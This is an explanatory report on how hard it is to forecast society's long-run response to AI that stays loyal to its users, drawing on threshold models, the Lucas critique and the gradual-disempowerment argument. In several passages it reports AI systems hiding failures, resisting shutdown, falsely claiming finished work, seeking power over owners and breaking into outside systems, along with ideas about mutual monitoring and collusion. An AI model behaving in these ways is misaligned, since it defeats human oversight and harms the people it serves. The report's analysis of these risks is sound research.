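# Forecasting the long-run societal effects of powerful AI that does not work against people

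## What is being forecast, and on what supposition

Forecasts of the long-run societal effects of AI try to predict how widely used AI systems will change a society's economy, its politics, what people know and what they value, in ways that last for decades. This report supposes that the systems do what their users ask, whereas much public argument about powerful AI concerns systems that might turn on the people who run them. It asks what would still happen to society under that supposition, and how much of it anyone could know beforehand.

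Suppose an accountant with a practice of twelve people hands her bookkeeping to an AI system, which does the work well and hides nothing from her. She dismisses nobody, but when a junior clerk leaves, she does not hire a replacement. Most other practices in the country do the same, and so do law offices, insurers and town halls. Ten years later, though no system has disobeyed anyone, society has changed in ways no user asked for. Starting wages for clerical work have dropped. Few people under thirty have learned the work in junior jobs, so the offices could not go back to working without AI even if they wanted to. A new political party draws its support from people angry that they never got a first job.

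The case is invented, though its first step is ordinary enough. In the survey of small firms behind PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. A skipped hire is hard to see, since no particular person loses a job. (The survey rests on what the firms themselves reported, and it tells us nothing about wages.)

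### What the supposition removes and what it leaves

A non-adversarial AI system is one that does not deceive, resist or attack its users or overseers. A forecaster who assumes that all widely used systems are non-adversarial can rule out deception, sabotage and takeover by AI, but not mistakes or deliberate misuse. Misuse remains possible because the definition covers only how a system treats its users and overseers, so a system that helps its user hurt someone else still counts as non-adversarial.

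The supposition also leaves competition in place. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, collected historical cases in which competition with rivals led societies to adopt things their leaders disliked. By their account, Japan largely did without firearms in the Tokugawa period and kept a samurai-dominated order for over two hundred years, but after 1853 it took up firearms again to hold off Western colonisers, along with Western customs and institutions that the old elite had not wanted. A firm or ministry that would rather not use AI may face a similar choice, even if no AI works against people.

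Their story about automated policing, which builds on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, shows how dependence arises. A police force uses AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. Reported crime falls, the force invests less in training people, and eventually nobody feels able to remove the systems. All of this can happen even if the systems obey. Supposing non-adversarial AI rules out only the later part of the story, in which the systems hide their failures, suppress complaints and oppose attempts to shut them down.

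Obedient AI can make it easier to concentrate power. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses this in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* A government that wants to go after its political opponents needs many officials, some of whom will leak or resign, but AI systems in the same posts would not. Barak still wants AI to stay obedient, because he thinks a machine that decides for itself when to leak state secrets would be deeply undemocratic. He would rather give courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own to watch the government with.

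Values can also shift without anyone intending it, if the societies or firms that do best with AI spread their habits to everyone else. Some writers argue that such pressures together would take away people's influence little by little, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

### Whether the supposition could hold

The AI incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations, show that non-adversarial AI is a supposition and no description of present systems. (An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals: a person, an animal, a corporation, an AI system.)

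Barak holds a view fairly close to the supposition. He writes that current models cheat, hallucinate and ignore instructions, but that their failures have something to do with the task. A model may satisfy the letter of a request and miss its point, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. By and large, it does not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment". It is useful in practice because copies of a model with no shared agenda will not collude, so they can monitor one another, and adding more monitors catches more failures. He does not define the concept precisely or guarantee that current models' behavior will last. Bounded misalignment is also looser than the supposition, since it includes models that deceive their users by claiming to have finished work they have not done.

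In the discussion under the essay, a critic objected that a system can be adversarial while staying on task. A system told to maximise profits could pursue exactly that and still push its owners aside, because power helps with almost any goal. On this view, even a slight difference between an agent's goals or beliefs and those of the people it serves can lead to adversarial behaviour, once the agent would gain by working against them and no trained-in rule, such as honesty, prevents it. Such differences are common. Many employees, for example, would put their career ahead of their employer, but this does little harm because few of them ever get the chance to gain much by it. Stronger AI systems that work alone for long stretches will get more chances.

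This seems a serious objection to assuming that the supposition will hold for thirty years, whatever one thinks of today's models. The critic also described a milder case, a system that never lies and openly gathers influence to steer the world towards what it thinks good, against the wishes of the people it serves. It is unclear whether the supposition rules out such a system, because that depends on how strictly one reads the word "resists".

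It is still worth supposing that AI systems will be loyal. Loyal systems might change wages, politics and habits in ways nobody chose, in which case making systems loyal would be only part of the work. Forecasters can find out whether this is so only by setting disloyalty aside for a while.

### Five places to look

A forecaster also needs some idea of what might change. Clarke and Whittlestone read widely in the literature on AI and society and picked out effects that could still matter to distant generations, such as a higher or lower chance of global catastrophe, or a regime that becomes nearly impossible to remove. They sorted these effects into five areas.

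- Science. If software can do parts of research itself, people can copy it and run many experiments at once. They thought very rapid progress possible and could not tell whether it would be good or bad, since dangerous fields might speed up more than protective ones.
- Cooperation and conflict. AI could help rival states make promises that the other side can check. It could also make hidden nuclear launch sites easier to find, which weakens deterrence. They saw more money going into the second sort of use.
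- Power and inequality. Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and so get more data, computing power and talent. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to strengthen (or in other cases weaken) its own cause.
- Epistemics, meaning how a society produces, spreads and checks information. Many groups could each use persuasive AI for a cause they sincerely believe in, and the public could still split into communities that hardly talk to one another.
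- Values. People might gain more deliberate control over where their society goes, or lose what control they could have had.

The supposition removes much of the last area, because much of the concern there was that AI systems with goals of their own would take control. Most of the other four areas still apply, since an arms race or a monopoly can arise without any disloyal AI. The survey uses "long-term" to mean effects felt roughly a hundred years out or more, while the forecasts here concern decades. It was also published in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and is based on the trends of that time. The survey is useful as an overview of topics, but it gives no probabilities, so nobody could mark it right or wrong.

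### Forecasts, scenarios and scores

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement about the future, with a probability or a range, that somebody can later score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

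Because the score squares the error, forecasters who claim more certainty than they have can expect a worse score. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who rounds up to certainty can expect 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Long-run questions are difficult to score this way because a forecast about 2056 can't be scored until 2056.

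A conditional forecast describes what will happen if a stated condition holds. Every forecast about a world of non-adversarial AI is conditional, and if the condition fails, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. The condition may also hold alongside other changes that affect the outcome. For example, a world where AI systems stay loyal for thirty years may well be one where governments regulated strictly or progress slowed, and either would affect wages. A forecast that wages will fall if AI stays non-adversarial therefore does not imply that AI will cause the fall.

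A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it need not come with a probability. Barak gives one for the outcome he calls a "hot mess", in which AI turns out very badly without any single event or cause to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the parties meant to become a four-year global conflict. In his story, people blame AI for job losses and public opinion sours. Construction of data centres slows, computing power runs short, and companies save it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government withholds new models from the public. Development continues in secret, China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. At one point AI systems act in the outside world without authority, which the supposition would rule out, but the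 plot barely depends on this.

If we break the story into eight steps and give each a generous probability of 0.8, given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely, even though it makes it easier to believe. Barak knows this and calls the story a rough outline of one possibility. He expects the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to go well on balance, but guesses that if it goes badly, it will probably go badly as a hot mess, with "no single cause". The guess is plausible, partly because it covers an enormous number of stories. That breadth would also make it very hard to score, because people would argue over the causes, as historians still do about the First World War.

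Forecasters who cannot wait to observe an outcome usually look to the past. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster takes to resemble the new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. To use invented numbers, if income gaps had widened within thirty years after twelve of twenty earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, the base rate would be 0.6. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about which class to use. AI belongs with electricity if it is seen as a tool, but if it is seen as a new kind of agent, it may belong with the corporation or with the arrival of newcomers in an already inhabited land.

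### How early these forecasts come

Governing a new technology well requires anticipating its effects while changing course is still easy, but the effects are hard to anticipate that early. Clarke and Whittlestone note that the literature calls this the Collingridge dilemma. Adoption figures give a rough idea of what stage AI has reached.

IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the latest American figure, which is that 24.2% of employers used AI in some business function in late October 2026. The share had been between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026. Use is often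 shallow, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a supplement to the Census survey, reports that 57% of American adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Other counts are far higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses corporate spending data from the company Ramp. A 2024 prediction that half of American firms would use AI by now would therefore be right on one measure and wrong on the other. A forecast for 2050 also needs a measure that stays the same until then, and the Census question changed twice within a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the answers of firms with at least 250 employees, where the share saying yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February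 2026. Between those dates, the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about any business function. In October 2026, after a presidential order, it changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

Age may matter more than any of these totals for effects that take decades. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 reported using generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Most of the people who will run firms and ministries in 2050 are closer in age to the younger group.

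Even short-range forecasts are hard at this stage. OpenAI hoped that ChatGPT would have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it came close to that number about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The miss is weak evidence, since a company's target is partly a wish. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms so far. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase.

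## Why theory expects the outcome to be hard to foresee

Social scientists and philosophers doubted long-range forecasts of society well before anyone applied those doubts to AI. Much of the doubt comes from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies, cities and financial markets. These systems have many interacting parts, and studying each part separately is not enough to predict how the whole will behave. The arguments vary widely in strength, and some prove less than people tend to assume.

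### Small differences and large outcomes

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), worked out how a crowd's behaviour follows from the preferences of its members. He gave each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person will join too. (Rioting gets safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.)

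Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person.

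In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r.

Evenly spread thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds lie close together, hardly anyone is ready to start, and at most about six people riot. As the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) passes about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100. He could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

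Chance has a similar effect. Suppose that for each threshold from 0 to 99, 1% of a city's people have that threshold, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will include nobody with threshold 0, so nobody will riot. Another 14% will include one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of the crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, and two cities with identical populations could end up with very different histories.

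Granovetter meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of new technology as well as riots. For example, accounting practices might each hand their bookkeeping to AI once enough competitors had done so. A forecaster with an excellent survey of how willing the average practice was could still be badly wrong about how many would do it.

People in this model follow their thresholds without error. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets them sometimes act on impulse, with an average error rate of about 3%, and also lets them leave the riot. At Granovetter's critical point, this noise made crowds easier to predict, contrary to what one would expect. With strict thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the simulated crowds, and the riot fizzled out in the rest. With a little noise, every crowd ended up with everyone rioting, usually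 within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined on impulse and filled the gap in the chain of thresholds. Groups of 1,000 got there in about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed hard to predict.

This is encouraging for forecasters, since societies are large. But the noise also made groups with too few instigators less predictable. They had reliably stayed quiet under strict thresholds, and now they sometimes erupted. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that surprises such as the Arab Spring may have started this way.

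Threshold models prove that a small difference can decide a large outcome, and that average preferences are not enough to predict one. They don't prove that most outcomes are this sensitive. Away from the critical points, where a small change can tip the result, a crowd behaves much the same whoever is in it. Neither paper tested the model on real crowds, although an experiment with an online song market found that chance differences in early choices affected which songs became hits. Nobody knows how close AI adoption is to a critical point.

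### People adapt

Forecasts based on regularities in past data, rather than on models of crowds, can also fail, for a reason the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976. Governments were comparing possible policies using equations fitted to past data. But those equations summarise people's choices, which depend partly on the policies people expect. A new policy therefore changes their choices, and the old equations no longer describe how they behave.

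The standard example concerns inflation. In past data, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment, so a government might accept more inflation to get more jobs. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short term, but denied that they could show what a new policy would do.

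AI could break a regularity without any change in policy. Suppose a town hall has for years received about forty letters of objection to each large building project, and hires staff on that basis. That number depended on how long it takes to write a letter. Once residents have AI that drafts a good objection in a minute, the number is no longer a useful guide to hiring, even if people object to the projects no more than before. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Gerrit Großmann, 2026) makes the general point that many institutions rely on the difficulty of large-scale action to limit how much of it they face, and that AI can remove this difficulty.

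Economists have disagreed about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, noted that American central bankers seemed to have changed their behaviour over several decades, yet tests often found no break in the fitted equations. He argued that the policy changes had been modest and that such equations respond only weakly to them. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) reports simulations of a policy shift about as large as the historical one. In these simulations the fitted equations broke, and the typical size of their errors also changed. The critique mattered once the analysis allowed for this change in the errors.

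Even if Rudebusch is right, his result supports relying on past patterns only when changes are modest. Handing a large share of a country's office work to AI would probably change people's choices far more than a new approach to interest rates would, so patterns from before AI are likely to be less reliable than his findings suggest.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave a more abstract argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge.

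The last clause greatly limits the conclusion. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions. People can also often predict that an advance will come without knowing what it will consist of, as when they expect batteries to get cheaper.

AI research is an example of both. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe how a language model's training error falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power. The specific abilities that come with lower error are much harder to predict. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. By September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind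 FrontierMath, had declared even the hardest tier of questions saturated.

Kolt and his co-authors, two legal scholars and a mathematician, compare the sudden arrival of new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. The comparison may not hold. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues point out that researchers doubt whether language models have shown such sudden jumps. Tao's forecast was too cautious whether or not the jumps were sudden.

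If AI systems take over a growing part of research, more of what happens in the coming decades will depend on discoveries, and Popper's argument will apply to more of it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody intended. Some of his reasons were that people don't know all the relevant facts, assume that what worked last time will work again, or want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other consequences. He also argued that a public prediction about human affairs, unlike one about a comet's orbit, becomes part of the situation it describes and can change the outcome. For example, Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated. In Merton's view, the socialists who spread this idea helped workers to organise, which slowed that trend.

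Software can now cause the same effect without anyone publishing anything. Kolt and colleagues note that algorithms that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and the algorithms then use those prices in their next predictions. Ensign and colleagues (2018), whose work Großmann describes, studied programs used to decide where police patrol. More officers in a district record more crime there, so the program assigns still more officers to it. This imbalance can keep growing even if police record crime accurately wherever they go, because the program receives much less data about the districts they don't visit.

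A public forecast about society can be right even when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose that 30% of accounting graduates will be without work in ten years if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast deters enough students to lower the actual figure by half a point. If a ministry publishes 30%, the forecast will be wrong, because the actual figure will be 30 − 15 = 15%. If it publishes 20%, the actual figure will be 30 − 10 = 20%, and the forecast will be right.

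When people react smoothly to a forecast, at least one such self-consistent number exists. (It solves the same kind of equation as the final size of Granovetter's riot.) If people react in jumps, there may be no such number. Suppose students ignore any forecast up to 20% and all abandon the subject if the forecast is higher. A forecast of 20% or less then leads to an outcome of 30%, and a forecast above 20% leads to a shortage of accountants. In practice, finding a self-consistent number is difficult because the ministry has to know how students will react, and Lucas's argument gives reasons to think that their reactions will change.

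### Knowing too late

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects become clear only once the technology is hard to change. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Change gets harder because firms and customers organize their work and lives around the technology. As an example of how little people know early on, Collingridge mentions a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, a problem people could already see.

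LaForge and colleagues think AI makes the dilemma worse because laws change in small steps, while the computing power used to train AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. They also warn of the opposite mistake, where policymakers panic about a new ability and pass rules that lock in what turns out to be the more dangerous feature.

The dilemma doesn't show that long-run effects are unknowable, since somebody may well foresee them but fail to convince anyone in time. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly. For example, an accounting practice that still trains a few junior clerks can go back to working without AI, whatever AI's effects turn out to be.

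### Systems with no shortcut

Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between. Some systems have no such shortcut, and finding out what happens after a million steps requires working through every step. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, named this property computational irreducibility.

The Game of Life, a program on a grid, is the usual example. Each square is on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are off at the next step. Although these rules are simple, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

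Even without a general procedure, many particular patterns are easy to predict. A block of four squares, for example, never changes. Some limits also hold for every pattern. Nothing can spread faster than one square per step in any direction, so a pattern that starts inside a 10 × 10 area must still fit inside a 210 × 210 area after 100 steps.

Nobody has proved that a society is irreducible in this sense, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since nobody can write down a society's rules. The idea is useful mainly as a warning about simulation. A computer model of a society has to leave almost everything out, and its results may depend on what the modeller kept. (This is a standing worry about agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors.)

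### What a new agent adds to a new tool

These reasons would also have applied to the steam engine. AI systems differ from earlier machines because they can be agents that choose between actions and learn from the results. Their owners can run as many copies as they can pay for, and the copies interact with people and with one another.

Faster learning makes the Lucas critique more serious. People may take years to adjust to a new tax, and in the meantime the old regularities still roughly hold. AI systems that look for the best response might adjust in days.

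Copying changes the distribution of thresholds. Suppose 100 firms let copies of one model decide when to adopt a new practice, and the copies, reasoning alike, all settle on a threshold of 25. If 24 other firms already use the practice, none of the 100 will adopt it. If 25 do, all 100 will. Human managers would have had different thresholds, so the change would have been more gradual and a forecaster would have had some warning. But a researcher can test one copy thoroughly and learn something about all of them, which is impossible with managers. Copying might therefore make individual decisions easier to predict while making the overall change more abrupt.

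Interacting agents can cause events that none of them would have caused alone. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Those programs were simple compared with AI agents that read the news and make plans.

These effects are also hard to forecast because most of the models social scientists would use assume that the actors are human. A model that fixes the list of actors in advance can't represent a change in what the actors are. Unemployment statistics, for example, count people. Theories of competition assume that rival firms make separate decisions, but two firms that set prices with copies of the same AI model might arrive at the same high price without communicating. It may become unclear what to count, since one woman directing fifty AI systems could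 be a worker for some purposes and a company for others.

A model's good record on human societies is therefore weaker evidence than usual that it will work on a society of people and AI systems. Existing models are not useless, since people will still own things, vote and get old.

### Obedient parts and an unwanted whole

Großmann's paper comes closest to assuming AI that does not work against people. He argues that nobody can precisely define or guarantee alignment (making AI act in line with human intentions or values), but in his last claim he grants it for the sake of argument. He thinks the society using these systems could still go wrong even if each one were aligned, because alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group.

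Großmann cites several experiments from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform can drive a population of AI agents towards the opposite of the position its members hold by default. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. These organisations were better than single models at reaching business goals but did worse on ethics. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents took part could substantially change the group's decisions.

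Großmann admits that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may have gone wrong partly because their members were already flawed. The studies also concern artificial groups of AI agents, and he extends their findings to whole societies mostly by analogy. They are suggestive evidence that good individual agents can form a group that behaves badly. Granovetter's model of crowds had already shown in theory that a group's behaviour need not match its members' wishes.

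Trouble can also spread through connections between systems. A power cut can bring down internet services, which can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar where many products rely on the same AI model, since one defect in the model can reach every product at once. They think the danger depends heavily on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems, which forecasters can at least measure. They also think an AI in a closed setting probably poses less severe risks.

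Großmann expects risks of this kind to become a major source of harm. The complexity of society is not enough to show this, because surprises may also be good. For example, sellers who care mostly about their own income together keep large cities fed. Showing that AI will lead to harm also requires an argument that the pressures involved favor harmful outcomes.

He also argues that AI systems may change the values by which people judge whether society is better off. He calls this "performative target shift" and gives the example of people gradually becoming more willing to let AI act on its own. If that happens, the people of 2056 might be content with a society that most people today would reject. A forecaster could describe that society correctly and still be wrong about whether its members would call it a success.

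### What stays predictable

Totals are often easier to predict than details, because independent surprises tend to cancel. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down but has a good idea of how many will. If staffing at each of 10,000 offices typically differs from its expected level by 10%, and these differences are independent, average staffing typically differs from its expected level by only about 10% / √10,000 = 0.1%.

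The calculation fails if the offices tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two offices is ρ, the average across a large number of them departs from its expected value by about 10% × √ρ, and adding more offices doesn't reduce this. With ρ = 0.25, the departure is 5%, fifty times as large as it would be if the offices were independent. Offices that rely on the same few AI models may well be more alike than offices staffed by people, so forecasters can't assume that totals will stay as steady as they used to be.

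Physical limits and accounting identities don't depend on anyone's behaviour. Data centres cannot use more electricity than power stations supply. If all income goes to either workers or owners, a fall of ten percentage points in the workers' share raises the owners' share by ten. Almost everyone who will be over thirty in 2056 is already alive. Such facts rule out many predictions, including some popular ones, but they leave the important choices open, since the income identity, for example, holds whether wages collapse or soar.

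### Planning without prediction

People can also prepare for events without predicting them, as a town does when it keeps a fire brigade without knowing where the next fire will be. For AI, LaForge and colleagues similarly recommend institutions that can grow quickly when something surprising happens, and an international observatory to record incidents and assess risks. Großmann wants regulators and developers to keep monitoring how AI affects society after its release, whereas a certificate would only cover the day of the test.

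Kolt and colleagues also argue for acting early on incomplete evidence, but only for risks where harm spreads from system to system. In those cases, the damage from waiting multiplies, while the cost of a safeguard often just adds up. Suppose the damage from a faulty trading tool doubles every week, and a safeguard costs the same amount each week. Waiting ten weeks saves ten weekly payments but lets the damage grow about a thousandfold. Even then, one should consider the benefits people lose by delaying a useful technology, because those can compound too.

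Planning of this sort needs less foresight than a forecast, but it still needs some. A town builds a fire brigade because it knows that houses burn. More ambitious proposals need much more foresight. LaForge and colleagues hope to find points where a small intervention could tip the whole system from a harmful pattern into a better one, as they think the founders of the postwar trading order did. Doing this deliberately requires knowing where the tipping point is and what lies beyond it. Granovetter could calculate that his crowd tips at a standard deviation of 12.2 only because the crowd was hypothetical and he had specified it himself. LaForge and colleagues leave open whether complexity thinking can yield specific tools for governing.

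### Uncertainty that cancels out and uncertainty that does not

Anyone deciding what to do about AI also needs to know which kinds of ignorance matter. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described one kind that does not, which she called simple cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road briefly holds up traffic, which slightly changes who meets whom and, eventually, which children are born. One of their descendants might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to descend from the people who would have met if the stranger had waited. Since the probability p of a harm of size V is the same whether or not the stranger is helped, the difference in expected harm is pV − pV = 0, and the possibility of a tyrant is no reason to refuse to help.

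She uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are particular reasons to expect one option to turn out better in the long run and other particular reasons to expect it to turn out worse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. One of her examples is giving to a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

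Both kinds occur with AI. If two practices are equally good places to work, which one hires a particular clerk makes an enormous difference that nobody can trace, but nobody needs to worry about the choice. Whether a country should let AI take over junior office work does deserve worry, because it might free young people for better jobs or leave a generation unskilled and resentful. A forecaster who sees these reasons on both sides and puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.5 has not shown that the reasons balance.

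## Arguments that the direction of change can be foreseen

Some writers on AI think the reasons for expecting opposite directions of change do not balance, and that a forecaster can know the direction in which society will change without knowing the steps along the way. This is possible in principle, even where chance plays a large part. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so someone who bets a euro on red loses an average of 1/37 of a euro, or about 2.7 cents, per spin. After 100 spins the average loss is €2.70, but luck typically moves the result by about €10, so over a third of players will be ahead. After 10,000 spins the average loss is €270 and luck typically moves the result by only €100, so about one player in 300 will be ahead.

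A roulette player's average loss grows in proportion to the number of spins, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so over a long enough run even a small casino edge decides the outcome. Society's direction may likewise be decided by a weak push, if it stays the same for decades. But people can notice a trend they dislike and act against it, whereas the casino's edge never changes, so much depends on whether the push would last.

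### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system rebels.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
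3. As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

The prediction depends mostly on the second step. Firms pay people because they need workers, and people with wages can buy coffee, so others grow, ship and roast it for them. Governments need taxes, soldiers and clerks, so they have a reason to run schools and keep the public reasonably content. Even dictators need people to staff their secret police. Kulveit and colleagues add that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

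They make a similar point about culture. Harmful ideas have always been limited because communities that adopted sufficiently ruinous ones tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. Ideas that AI systems could spread among themselves would not face that limit.

No modern economy has been able to do without workers. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments fund themselves from oil or similar income. These governments depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think this makes them less accountable.

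Norway is a counterexample, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Pensioners are another. They do little paid work, yet most rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. That is a fair answer, but if good institutions protected Norwegians, the effect of AI will depend on the institutions each country has when the need for workers falls, and countries may go in different directions.

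Kulveit and colleagues respond to another objection, that the market, the state and public opinion would keep one another in check. They point out that their influence on one another can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

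But losses of influence that reinforce each other don't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose that for each point of influence people lose in the economy, they lose half a point in politics, and vice versa. An initial loss of one point in the economy then grows to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which levels off at about 1.33 points. If each point lost in one area led to a loss of 1.1 points in the other, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Whether the loss becomes permanent therefore depends on how strong these links are. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect such links but don't estimate their strength.

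Rising incomes would not refute the argument, because in its milder version people stay rich and lose only their influence, much as Indigenous art in North America now flourishes inside states where Indigenous peoples have little power. A test therefore has to measure influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for instance, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The argument would look much weaker if labour's share of income fell by a third in several countries over twenty years, but voters there could still remove their governments and still got good schools and hospitals.

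### What competition selects

Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave a general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its features, and does better or worse because of them, which includes companies and software as well as animals. Hendrycks expected competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. This report assumes that AI does not work against people, which rules out such systems, but obedient systems and the firms that use them would still compete.

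Suppose that law firms that let AI file documents unchecked have 1% of the market, and that the ratio of their business to other firms' business grows by 10% a year. They will have half the market after about 48 years, even if no lawyer thinks this is good for the profession. If the ratio grows by 50% a year, this will take about 11 years.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming societies therefore had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced.

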